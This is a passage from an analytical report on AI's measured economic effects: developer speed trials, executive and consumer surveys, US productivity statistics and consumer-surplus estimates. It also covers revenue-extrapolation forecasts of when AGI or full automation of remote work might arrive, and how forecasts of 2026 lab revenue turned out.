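| Becker and colleagues | 16 experienced developers | Mostly Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | Time per task | 19% longer (2% to 39% longer) |
| METR follow-up, returning developers | 10 | Tools from late 2025 | Time per task | 18% shorter (38% shorter to 9% longer) |
| METR follow-up, new developers | 47 | Tools from late 2025 | Time per task | 4% shorter (15% shorter to 9% longer) |

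Both of the follow-up's confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helped most, and METR thinks its estimates of the speedup are probably too low. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off some developers.

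*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), found an average speed-up of 6 percent across the sample, but 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected to go much faster with AI. Even the 12 percent figure comes only from tasks that developers were willing to risk doing by hand.

METR's later pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 avoided the problem by giving everyone the same task. But it compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how either group would have done without AI. The gain from using AI at all is getting harder to measure because so few programmers will work without it. That reluctance is some evidence they find it valuable, though the developers in the 2025 trial also thought AI was helping them.

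### From a faster task to more output

A programmer who writes code twice as fast doesn't produce twice as much software, because writing code is only part of the job. If a worker spends a share s of her time on a task and AI makes that task k times as fast, her total output rises by this factor:

total speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If AI doubles the coding speed of a developer who spends 30 percent of her time coding, her output rises by 18 percent (1/0.85). If AI made coding instantaneous, her output would rise by only 43 percent, because meetings, design and testing would take as long as before.

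Anthropic, an extreme case, reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his personal view, calculates from this that coding agents alone at least doubled researchers' total output. He assumes that lines of code are as good and as concise as they used to be, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. By the formula above, an eightfold coding speed-up would double total output if coding took up about 60 percent of the job.

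The extra work done with AI also tends to be less valuable. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working about three times as fast but producing work worth only 1.4 to 2 times as much. For example, AI may save a developer many hours on a dashboard that nobody would have paid for before, but the dashboard may be worth very little to the firm.

Epoch AI used AI models to estimate how long each change to OpenAI's public Codex repository would take an experienced engineer without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced more than an estimated 24 hours' worth of work. However, the code could be worth far less to OpenAI than that much engineering time would cost.

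The firm then has to turn the saved time into something it can sell. In OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), users report saving 40 to 60 minutes a day. If a third of a firm's staff save an hour of an eight-hour day, or 12.5 percent, and half of that time goes into extra output, the firm produces about 2 percent more. It may produce no more at all if the rest of the firm can't keep up, for example because one lawyer still approves every contract. A firm without extra orders gains only if it cuts hours or staff.

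### What executives report

The largest survey of firms found that AI had very little effect on productivity. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports responses from senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, collected mostly between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69 percent of the firms used AI, but 89 percent of the executives reported no effect on productivity, defined as the volume of sales per employee, over the previous three years.

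The average gain was 0.29 percent over the three years. The economists calculated it from five possible answers, counting a small effect as 2.5 percent and a large one (above 5 percent) as 7.5 percent. A firm that had doubled its productivity would therefore be counted as gaining only 7.5 percent. Few firms can have gained that much, since 89 percent reported no effect, but a handful could still raise the true average noticeably.

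The executives surveyed were unusually reliable respondents. Central banks helped recruit three of the four panels, staff checked the executives' identities, and the executives' past forecasts of their own firms' sales and employment had been accurate. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or 2.3 percent in the United States.

Light use explains part of the result. The executives used AI for about 1.5 hours a week, and US employees reported about 1.8 hours. If AI doubled the executives' speed in that time, it would save them 1.5 hours, less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week.

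Another survey from the same months found a larger gain. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 executives and concluded that AI adoption was widespread but shallow, with most firms doing little more than buying subscriptions. According to AI Native Landscape, a website that collects AI statistics, the executives put the productivity gain at 1.8 percent for 2025, but their answers about revenue implied only 0.6 percent. Baslandze and colleagues think revenue is probably lagging behind productivity. A simpler possibility is that people overestimate how much AI helps them, as the developers in METR's first trial did.

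The wording of the question may explain much of the difference between the two surveys. Yotzov and colleagues asked about sales per employee, which is closer to the revenue-based measure behind the lower figure than to an executive's general sense of productivity.

Both surveys came before most of the growth in AI sales. *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), by the consultancy McKinsey, surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June. Eighty percent said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37 percent said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit. Six percent credited AI with at least 5 percent of operating profit and called its impact significant. The two profit measures were roughly unchanged from a year earlier, while the labs' revenue had grown several-fold.

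These results conflict less with the labs' sales than they seem to. Relatively few customers supply most of Anthropic's revenue, so a survey that counts firms equally mostly covers firms that spend little on AI. Researchers would need to survey the heavy spenders to learn what customers get for their money, and none of these surveys identifies them.

### Payroll records and accounts

Records that firms already keep don't rely on opinion, but so far they show more about jobs than output. Yotzov and colleagues cite Humlum and Vestergaard, who found that chatbots had almost no effect on Danish workers' pay or working hours as of 2024. They also cite a study of US payroll data by Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and colleagues, which estimated that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 16 percent relative to other workers. A firm that does the same work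 with fewer junior employees has become more productive, but payroll data don't measure how much work gets done.

In Britain, Yotzov and colleagues matched their survey to company accounts. Firms with higher value added per employee were more likely to use AI, and so were firms whose productivity grew faster in 2025. AI may have caused some of that growth, but well-run firms adopt new technology earlier, so the same pattern would appear even if AI had no effect on productivity.

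### The claim that 95 percent get no return

A much better-known claim is that 95 percent of companies get nothing from AI. It comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by four people connected with NANDA, an MIT project on AI agents. Fortune reported it in August 2025 as a finding that 95 percent of companies' AI pilots were failing, and the story contributed to a fall in technology shares.

The report found nothing of the kind, according to Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast. It counted how many organisations had reached each stage with AI tools built for a particular purpose:

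| Stage | Share of all organisations |
|---|---|
| Investigated a custom AI tool | 60% |
| Ran a pilot | 20% |
| Put a tool into successful use | 5% |

The other 95 percent includes the 80 percent that never ran a pilot. A quarter of those that ran one succeeded. The report itself, too, wrongly describes the whole 95 percent as failed pilots.

It also counted a project as a success only if the project had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit within six months, so projects that broke even counted as failures. The figure excluded ordinary chatbots, which staff at more than 90 percent of the companies regularly used for work.

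Wiblin argues that a quarter is an impressive success rate for the models of 2024. But that figure is no more reliable than the 5 percent it replaces. Fortune described 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, while the report had 52 interviews and 153 survey responses. If the 5 percent comes from the interviews, as Wiblin thinks, it represents two or three organisations. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 16 percent for three successes out of 52, and from about 11 to 60 percent for three successes among ten pilots.

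The trade publication BigDATAwire also criticised the report for not explaining how it reached its main number. Its four writers were developing or selling agent systems, which the report recommended as the remedy. ISG's *State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025), from a consultancy that also sells services, found that one in four AI initiatives achieved the expected return on growth. That is consistent with the corrected figure, but the two define success differently, so the match may be a coincidence. McKinsey's 37 percent is a better guide to how many organisations see any effect on profit.

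### National productivity

US businesses outside farming produced 2.1 percent more per hour in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) then revised this to 2.4 percent. The average since 1947 is 2.2 percent.

Productivity growth has averaged 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle. The current cycle began three years before ChatGPT was released, though some people credit AI for the improvement.

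Single quarters are even less informative, because productivity growth rises and falls too sharply within a year for changes in AI's usefulness to be the cause. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 5.2 percent in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but only 0.3 percent in the first quarter of 2026, as Quartz (2026) reported. The rate was 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from the Bureau's first estimate of 3.6 percent.

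Brynjolfsson has argued in the Financial Times that AI is already raising US productivity. His evidence was that output grew 3.7 percent in the fourth quarter of 2025 while statisticians cut their count of new jobs by about 403,000. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* objects that the figures are noisy and that building data centres may account for much of the growth. Building a data centre adds to output even if the centre is never put to good use. The Decoder also notes that Brynjolfsson co-founded an AI consulting firm.

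Another way to isolate AI's share is to add up what firms report. A gain of 0.29 percent over three years is about 0.1 percentage points a year, too little to notice. The revenue-based figure from Baslandze and colleagues, 0.6 percent in 2025, would be about a quarter of a normal year's productivity growth if it held for the whole economy, and nobody has a much firmer estimate.

Forecasts disagree even more. The economist Daron Acemoglu uses a result called Hulten's theorem:

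rise in productivity = share of GDP in the affected tasks × average cost saving on them

If AI took over tasks worth 5 percent of GDP and cut their cost by 14 percent, productivity would rise 0.7 percent. Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise output per unit of all inputs by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. Briggs and Kodnani of Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that AI could add 1.5 percentage points to annual growth in output per hour for a decade. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, a review of this research, traces such disagreements to different assumptions about how many tasks AI can do, how fast firms adopt it, and how much they invest in the changes that make it useful. Acemoglu's approach is weakest if AI creates new kinds of work, because his formula counts only savings on existing tasks.

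### How large an effect would show

AI spending is still small compared with the cost of labour. The US economy produces a little over $30 trillion a year, and about half of that, roughly $16 trillion, goes to pay and benefits. The two labs' combined sales in the third quarter of 2026 were $27 billion, an annual rate of $108 billion. If half came from American businesses, those businesses spent about $1 on the labs' models for every $300 they spent on labour.

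Productivity growth depends on how much that spending increased. A year earlier, the labs' sales were running at about $19 billion a year, so they rose by about $90 billion. Suppose again that American businesses accounted for half of this, or $45 billion. The table shows how much it would have raised output per hour, if the hours saved went into equally valuable work:

| Labour saved by each extra dollar spent on AI | Total saving | Addition to the year's productivity growth |
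|---|---|---|
| $1 | $45 billion | 0.3 percentage points |
| $3 | $135 billion | 0.8 percentage points |
| $10 | $450 billion | 2.8 percentage points |

If buyers only broke even, the effect on national figures would be as large as the Bureau's revision from 2.1 to 2.4 percent. Ordinary fluctuations could easily hide even a threefold return, so national figures can't show whether the typical buyer is wasting money or tripling it.

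A tenfold return, by contrast, would have added more than all the growth the Bureau measured, so productivity from every other source would have had to fall. Either buyers gained much less than that, or most of the gain is still to come, or official statistics don't count it. Including what businesses spend on AI from other companies would roughly double the spending, which strengthens the case against very high immediate returns.

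### Why revenue has grown faster than output

The small scale of spending explains why national productivity has barely moved, but not why so many people who use AI at work report gains that their firms can't find. Economists and critics have offered four main reasons for this gap, each with its own predictions.

The first obstacle is slow reorganisation. A hospital that uses AI to write up notes faster may treat no more patients until it changes its appointment times and staffing. If this is the main obstacle, firms that redesign their work should gain earliest, and gains should keep growing for years even if the models stop improving. McKinsey's data fit the first prediction. Nearly three quarters of the organisations with large profits from AI had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. But the successful firms may have had more money and better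 managers to begin with.

The productivity J-curve, described by Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson in 2021, is a claim about measurement. To use a major new technology well, firms must invest in training, data and new ways of working. Accountants treat most of this as a running cost, so the effort counts as an input but the improved organisation it creates doesn't count as output. Suppose a firm has 100 workers and ten of them spend a year rebuilding its processes around AI:

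| Year | Units sold | Value of new processes, in units | Measured output per worker | True output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rebuilding | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| After | 110 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 percent and then jumps by 22 percent, which gives the curve its J shape. True productivity rises by 10 percent without ever falling. The theory therefore predicts weak productivity figures while firms are investing heavily, followed by figures that overstate the technology's benefits.

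The J-curve probably explains little of the gap before 2026. It requires large investments that don't appear in firms' accounts, such as reorganising work, and Baslandze and colleagues found that most firms had bought little more than subscriptions. The theory fits the heaviest users of coding agents better, since some of them are reorganising how they make software.

A third reason is that statisticians measure free and improved services poorly. If a bank's customers get better answers at no extra charge, the bank's sales don't rise, and statisticians may miss the improvement. If this explanation is right, the gain is real but may never appear in GDP, and surveys of users should find large benefits even where productivity is flat. Poor measurement can't easily explain why AI hasn't raised profits at more companies, because a saving in labour would appear in a firm's own accounts even if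 statisticians missed it.

The last possibility is that much of the spending produces no return. In that case, careful trials should find little benefit, and customers should cut back once they check the results. McKinsey found that about a fifth of organisations were limiting their use of AI because of its operating costs, but 60 percent of respondents expected their organisation to invest more over the next year. Anthropic's existing customers had also raised their spending sharply.

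Slow reorganisation seems to fit the evidence up to mid-2026 best, because it explains both the gains that individuals report and the shallow use in most firms. Its weakness is that supporters can always say that firms need more time. A fair test would be whether the share of firms with higher profits from AI starts to rise. That share stayed flat in the year to June 2026, even as more organisations spread AI across their operations.

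Executives' forecasts are a poor substitute for that test. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year, but only 14 percent then reported that it had. Forecasts of higher productivity may be just as premature.

### What users would need to be paid to give AI up

If much of AI's benefit isn't counted in GDP, researchers have to ask users about it. The best-known estimate, $172 billion a year, comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who surveyed representative samples of US adults who use AI. They asked each person whether they would give up every AI tool for a month in exchange for a sum chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The offers were hypothetical.

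The economists then fitted a curve to the answers. It can be written as:

share who keep AI = 1 / (1 + (offer / median)^b)

The median is the offer that half of users would accept, and b determines how fast refusals fall as the offer rises. In March 2026 the median was about $11 a month. The average, which is the area under the curve up to $500, was $124.50. The annual total follows:

$124.50 × 115.3 million users × 12 months ≈ $172 billion

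The average is eleven times the median because a minority of users value AI very highly, so the total is sensitive to the economists' choice of a $500 cap. With the curve that reproduces their average (b of about 0.41), a cap of $200 would give a total of roughly $90 billion, and a cap of $1,000 roughly $280 billion. The economists consider their cap cautious because 12 percent refused even $500, but that offer was hypothetical, and people who refused it might well accept real money.

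The estimate may also be too high, because people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and because members of an online panel may be keener on technology than other users. Respondents may also forget about the AI built into search engines and customer service, which would make the estimate too low. Most of these errors should stay the same when the same questions are asked again, so the trend is more reliable than the level.

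In an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated the surplus for 2024 at $97 billion, against about $7 billion of US revenue. Collis concluded that users received about 93 percent of the gains. But he used an average of $98 a month, which matches the July 2025 survey, while a small survey from December 2024 found a median of only 52 cents. The estimate may therefore apply 2025 valuations to 2024 users.

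The comparison with revenue is also less reliable than it looks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' $172 billion surplus is for early 2026, but the $14 billion they compare it with is a forecast for 2025 that the research firm Gartner made in July of that year.

Some of this surplus may explain why firms can't find productivity gains. Nearly half of the people surveyed used AI for work. An employee who finishes a report an hour early and goes home gains an hour of free time that she might want a lot of money to give up. Her employer receives the same report, so the firm's measured productivity doesn't change.

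An update by Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the estimate at $183 billion by July 2026, 58 percent more than a year earlier. The two labs' combined run rate grew more than fivefold over roughly the same period. Between March and July, the value per user fell slightly, and all the growth in the estimate came from new users. In the same months, businesses' spending on coding agents was pushing the labs' revenue to new records.

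## Whether revenue growth can date future milestones

Several forecasters have extended the labs' revenue curves to estimate when AI will reach a milestone. The milestone is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI that can do most of the work people do. The method needs today's revenue, a growth rate and a guess at what revenue will be when the milestone arrives:

years to the milestone = log(revenue at the milestone / revenue today) / log(yearly growth factor)

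A lab that earns $10 billion a year and grows tenfold a year would reach $1 trillion in two years.

### The main extrapolations

In early 2026, Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, used Anthropic's revenue growth to estimate when AGI would arrive. The company's annual revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years, to about $10 billion. He guessed that the leading AI company would be earning between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year when AGI arrived. If Anthropic kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $10 trillion at the end of 2028, so AGI would arrive between those dates.

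Larsen defined AGI as AI so useful that AI research would slow down more without the AIs than without the humans. He chose $10 trillion as the upper limit because it is about a tenth of the world economy. He reasoned that if one company earned that much, the whole AI industry would probably earn at least half of today's world output, and AI that valuable would probably be AGI. He trusted this range more than the growth rate, which he expected to fall.

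In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research estimated when AI would account for 20 percent of US GDP, or about $6 trillion, a milestone that doesn't depend on a definition of AGI. He put AI companies' revenue at $20 billion, half of it from the United States, and assumed it would keep tripling each year. He also guessed that AI adds ten times as much to GDP as the companies earn. US revenue would then have to reach $600 billion, 60 times its level at the time. That would take 3.7 years, which gave him a date of early or mid-2029.

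Greenblatt's second milestone was the full automation of remote work, which he valued at $20 trillion a year worldwide. With the same tenfold multiplier, AI companies' revenue would then be $2 trillion a year, a level he expected it to reach in late 2029 if growth held. He doesn't consider revenue extrapolation a great method, and he gave only about a 30 percent chance that growth would hold until revenue reached $2 trillion.

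He was responding to *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025), which used the same milestone and reached a much later date. Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, started from wages. Jobs that people can do from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States, which accounts for about a quarter of the world economy. Multiplying by four gives about $30 trillion, which Erdil reduced to $20 trillion because poorer countries have fewer such jobs. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at its past rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years.

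Most of the gap between these two dates comes from different assumptions about how much of the value of automated work AI companies capture. Greenblatt assumed they would receive a tenth of it, while Erdil's threshold requires Nvidia's revenue to equal the whole wage bill. If Nvidia needed only a tenth of that, or $2 trillion, and its revenue doubled every year, Erdil's date would move 3.3 years earlier, to about 2029. But Erdil expected growth to slow. His median estimate for full automation of remote work was about 20 years, and he gave it a 30 percent chance of happening within ten.

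Two other calculations don't depend on a definition of AGI. They extend revenue growth until AI revenue is as large as the world economy. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* started from $20 billion growing 4.1-fold a year and reached $100 trillion around the end of 2031. You and Bye treated threefold yearly growth as tenfold every two years, so revenue grows a thousandfold in six years, an estimate they call "very naive".

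| Forecaster | Revenue extrapolated | Yearly growth | Milestone | Revenue needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larsen | Leading lab | 10-fold | AI research depends more on AIs than on people | $100 billion to $10 trillion | End of 2026 to end of 2028 |
| Greenblatt | AI companies, US sales | 3-fold | AI is 20% of US GDP | $600 billion | Early to mid-2029 |
| Greenblatt | AI companies, all sales | 3-fold | Full automation of remote work | $2 trillion | Late 2029 |
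| Erdil, before any slowdown | Nvidia | About 2-fold | Full automation of remote work | $20 trillion | 2032 to 2033 |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | Frontier AI companies | 4.1-fold | Revenue matches the world economy | $100 trillion | End of 2031 |
| You and Bye | OpenAI and Anthropic | 3-fold | Revenue matches the world economy | About $100 trillion | 2032 |

### The same calculation from late 2026

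OpenAI and Anthropic's latest combined run rate, $131 billion, would have to grow 76-fold to reach $10 trillion. The date depends heavily on the growth rate:

| Yearly growth | Basis for the rate | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | The labs' pace in October 2026 | 8.2 | Early 2035 |
| 2-fold | Illustration | 6.3 | Early 2033 |
| 3-fold | You and Bye's naive calculation | 3.9 | Late 2030 |
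| 7.5-fold | The labs' pace from January to August 2026 | 2.2 | Early 2029 |

The highest and lowest growth rates come from the same two companies in the same year, but they give dates six years apart. The starting figure matters much less than the growth rate. Counting both labs' sales gross would raise the total to about $150 billion, but at threefold annual growth the date would be only six weeks earlier. The threshold matters more than the starting figure, because if the right threshold were $1 trillion instead of $10 trillion, threefold growth would reach it 2.1 years sooner.

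Larsen's growth assumption held up well in 2026. Tenfold annual growth from $10 billion would have put Anthropic at $68 billion at the end of October, and its actual run rate was $81 billion. But most of that growth came early in the year. At the pace of the three months to October, about 2.4-fold a year, Anthropic would pass $100 billion around January 2027 and $10 trillion in the spring of 2032. Larsen's two-year window between those milestones would stretch to more than five years.

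### How much the capture share matters

Greenblatt's first forecast also depends on his guess that AI companies receive a tenth of the value they add to GDP. The table reruns it from the latest combined run rate, again assuming that half comes from the United States:

| Capture share | US revenue needed | Date at 3-fold growth | Date at 2-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $300 billion | April 2028 | February 2029 |
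| 10% (Greenblatt) | $600 billion | December 2028 | February 2030 |
| 20% | $1.2 trillion | July 2029 | February 2031 |
| 33% | $2 trillion | January 2030 | November 2031 |
| 100% | $6 trillion | January 2031 | June 2033 |

A smaller capture share makes the date earlier, because each dollar of revenue corresponds to more GDP. Doubling the share delays the date by about eight months if revenue triples each year, and by a year if it doubles. So even a bad guess about the share shifts the date less than a bad guess about growth over several years.

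Greenblatt's 10 percent looks too low for 2026. If each extra dollar businesses spent on AI had saved ten dollars of labour, the gain would have exceeded all US productivity growth in the year to the third quarter. Benefits of AI that don't appear in GDP can't justify the figure, because his milestone is a share of GDP. He also considered lower multipliers of three and five, which he thought would add about a year to his forecast.

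### Is the argument circular?

One critic compared Larsen's argument to watching a puppy double in size and concluding that it will outgrow every known dog. Anthropic could earn $10 trillion a year by 2028 only if it had something like AGI. Anyone who doubts that AGI will arrive by then should therefore also doubt that revenue will get that high, and extrapolating past revenue growth gives them no reason to change their mind.

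A defender replied that the argument is about the speed of improvement, which revenue growth measures, and that it looks circular because of the word "AGI". Without that word, the claim is that Claude will take over large parts of the economy within a few years if growth continues. Another reply to the comparison with a growing dog was that every dog stops growing, whereas AI could in principle do everything people do in the economy.

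The critic is right that revenue Anthropic hasn't earned yet is not evidence. Revenue it has earned can be. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI within three years a 20 percent chance. She thinks revenue has a 90 percent chance of tripling next year if AGI is that close, and a 30 percent chance if it isn't. If revenue does triple, her estimate should rise to 43 percent:

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.43

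If revenue doesn't triple, the probability that AGI is near should fall to 3 percent. The size of this update depends on how much more likely fast growth is if AGI is near than if it isn't, and people who expect today's models to keep spreading for years will think the difference is small.

A company can reach the lower end of Larsen's range, $100 billion, without AGI. Walmart's revenue is about $700 billion a year and Toyota's is about $330 billion. A defender of the argument noted that Walmart mostly takes spending that would have happened anyway, while AI labs sell something new. The distinction is fair, but a new product can also reach $100 billion without replacing researchers.

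Anthropic's run rate has come close enough to $100 billion to test this. Using METR's estimate, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI had made the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast, so removing the AIs would slow research by about 40 percent. Removing the people would probably slow it by more, since METR judged in June that Mythos 5 couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Anthropic therefore probably reached an $81 billion run rate without having AGI by Larsen's definition.

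### Whether growth will slow

Erdil expects a slowdown mainly because of the history of the internet. Internet companies' worldwide revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion. In the quarter-century since, it has doubled at most twice after adjusting for inflation. Someone who extrapolated the 1990s trend in 2000 would have predicted that internet companies would earn more than the entire world economy within a decade.

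Erdil considered two ways Nvidia's growth might slow. In one, annualised revenue would keep rising by roughly $20 billion every quarter, as it did from early 2023 to early 2025. At that rate, it would take about 250 years to reach $20 trillion, which Erdil thought far too pessimistic. Nvidia has already grown faster than this. With revenue above $100 billion, adding $80 billion a year would mean annual growth of less than 80 percent, but Nvidia's revenue kept roughly doubling each year.

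Erdil preferred an intermediate assumption, that the growth rate falls by about 30 percent each time revenue doubles. If the two labs start out tripling their revenue each year, the first doubling takes 7.6 months, the second 10.8 and the third 15.5. Reaching $10 trillion then takes about 12 years instead of four, which moves the date from 2030 to 2039.

Greenblatt also thought growth would probably slow, but less than in other industries, because AI revenue grows mostly through improvements in the technology. He saw no particular reason for those improvements to slow until investment or computing power ran short. Growth could speed up if more capable AI had new uses or helped companies adopt it. Both he and Erdil expected AI eventually to contribute to its own growth. Erdil thought this would happen only after AI had automated much of the economy, too late to sustain the growth that an extrapolation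 to that point assumes.

Forecasts based on recent growth can be wrong even a couple of months ahead. Landymore reports that OpenAI's revenue grew 50 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026. At that pace, its run rate would have risen from $50 billion at the end of September to about $65 billion by the end of November, but it was still about $50 billion, according to the report cited by Forlini. Anthropic told investors in its filing that its growth might slow sharply, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026). Companies about to sell shares routinely list such risks, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely a slowdown is.

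### Which revenue to extrapolate

Epoch AI fitted growth rates of 10-fold a year for Anthropic and 3.4-fold for OpenAI. These rates are from before the 2026 surge, but they show how much depends on the choice of company. The table uses each lab's latest run rate and asks when it would reach $1 trillion:

| Revenue | Yearly growth | Date it reaches $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, long-run trend | 10-fold | December 2027 |
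| Anthropic, trend after July 2025 | 7-fold | February 2028 |
| Anthropic, August to October 2026 | 2.4-fold | September 2029 |
| OpenAI, long-run trend | 3.4-fold | May 2029 |
| OpenAI, October and November 2026 | None | Never |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's long-run revenue trends can't both continue for long. Another reader of Larsen's argument pointed out that if they did, Anthropic would earn $10 trillion at the end of 2028 and OpenAI only about $800 billion, although their models have been about equally capable. OpenAI could then make far more money by renting its computers to Anthropic than by using them itself. Part of Anthropic's growth also came from winning business that might otherwise have gone to OpenAI, and that source of growth eventually runs out.

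Using the labs' combined revenue avoids this problem, but it still leaves out Google and other large companies that build AI into their own products. Erdil chose Nvidia partly because it sells chips to those companies and partly because it publishes quarterly accounts. But Nvidia's customers buy chips to meet the demand they expect in future years, so its revenue could keep rising for some time after spending on AI itself had stopped growing, or fall while use was still growing.

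Revenue from the final users of AI would be the most relevant for dating a milestone such as the automation of remote work, since an employer who replaces a worker with AI pays for the AI. The labs' revenue is a closer measure of this spending than Nvidia's revenue.

### Revenue per unit of computing

Labs need computers to serve customers, and data centres take longer to build than sales take to grow. Revenue can be divided into three factors:

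revenue = computing power × share that serves customers × revenue per unit of that computing power

One critic expected Anthropic's computing power to only triple in 2027. If the share serving customers stayed the same, tenfold revenue growth would require each unit of computing power to bring in 3.3 times as much revenue. Three such years in a row would require a 37-fold increase in revenue per unit. Moving computers from research to serving customers would reduce the required increase only temporarily.

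Erdil estimated in 2025 that the AI industry earned about $10,000 a year for every H100 (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) or equivalent. That figure had barely changed since ChatGPT came out, although the models had improved enormously. Nearly all revenue growth had come from adding chips. He saw no reason to expect revenue per chip to rise dramatically before AI automated the whole economy, and thought it might even fall by 2030.

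Anthropic's accounts suggest the critic was too pessimistic, at least about that company. In the first nine months of 2025 it earned about 58 cents for every dollar it spent on computing, and in the same months of 2026 it earned $1.77. This threefold rise in a year is roughly what he had said tenfold growth would require. But the figure peaked at about $2.10 in the second quarter and fell to $1.70 in the third, when Anthropic rented a lot of expensive computing at short notice. These ratios also include computing for research, so they don't show how much of the rise came from higher margins and how much from using a larger share of the computing to serve customers.

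More efficient models could raise revenue per chip without raising prices, since the same chips would complete more tasks. But competition pushes labs to pass the savings on to customers, so a lab's revenue per chip would rise only if it had a lead over its rivals or if the number of tasks people want done grew very rapidly.

Annual sales of $10 trillion would require 200 gigawatts of computers serving customers, at the highest sales figure reported for Anthropic, $50 million a year per megawatt. That is about the output of 200 large nuclear reactors. Anthropic seems to be planning for much less. According to EconoTimes, it has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. This averages about $108 billion a year, which would support annual sales of about $190 billion at $1.77 of sales per dollar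 of computing.

Anthropic will surely sign more contracts if demand keeps growing, so $190 billion isn't a ceiling. But a lab's budget isn't the only limit on supply. Greenblatt expected the world's chip factories to run out of spare capacity around 2029, the same year his extrapolations reach their milestones.

### Trillions from today's AI

AI not much better than today's might also earn trillions, given enough time to spread. Another critic of Larsen's argument imagined AI that was still poor at manual work, writing or AI research but excellent at engineering, medicine and law. He thought the world already spends enough on expert work of this kind for AI companies to earn $10 trillion a year from it.

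A defender agreed that this could happen over about a decade, and narrowed the argument to the next few years. If Anthropic or OpenAI earned $10 trillion by 2029, slightly improved versions of current models couldn't explain it, because companies wouldn't have had time to build the products and reorganise whole industries around them. AI that could take over a professional's job would spread much faster.

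This makes the revenue threshold depend on the date. At 7.5-fold growth, the two labs would reach $10 trillion in early 2029, and AGI would be a reasonable explanation. If growth slowed as Erdil expects, they would reach it in 2039, and the gradual spread of less capable AI might be enough to explain the revenue. Slower growth therefore delays the forecast date and weakens the reason to expect AGI then.

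How much gaps in AI's skills matter also depends on the milestone. AI with serious gaps in its office skills can't fully automate remote work, however widely it spreads, but it could account for 20 percent of US GDP, since a few very large uses might be enough.

### How forecasts for 2026 turned out

People who forecast AI revenue have mostly guessed too low. At the end of 2024, a survey asked 421 people to predict the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI a year later. Their median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The forecasts were too low even though half of the respondents expected AI to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

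The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August. The correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to grow two- to threefold, so even with the correct figure, the more optimistic of them would have predicted only about $19 billion. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold, so most of the error came from underestimating growth.

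In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored a later set of predictions in October 2026. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a $90 billion run rate by the end of 2026, but the labs passed $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion that month.

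Todd's own median forecast for the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which he said might be too high. The labs would have to grow by more than 70 percent in December to reach it. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who had also badly underestimated revenue for 2025, came closer. At the start of 2026, she predicted $110 billion for December, including xAI, and gave an 80 percent chance that the figure would be below $300 billion.

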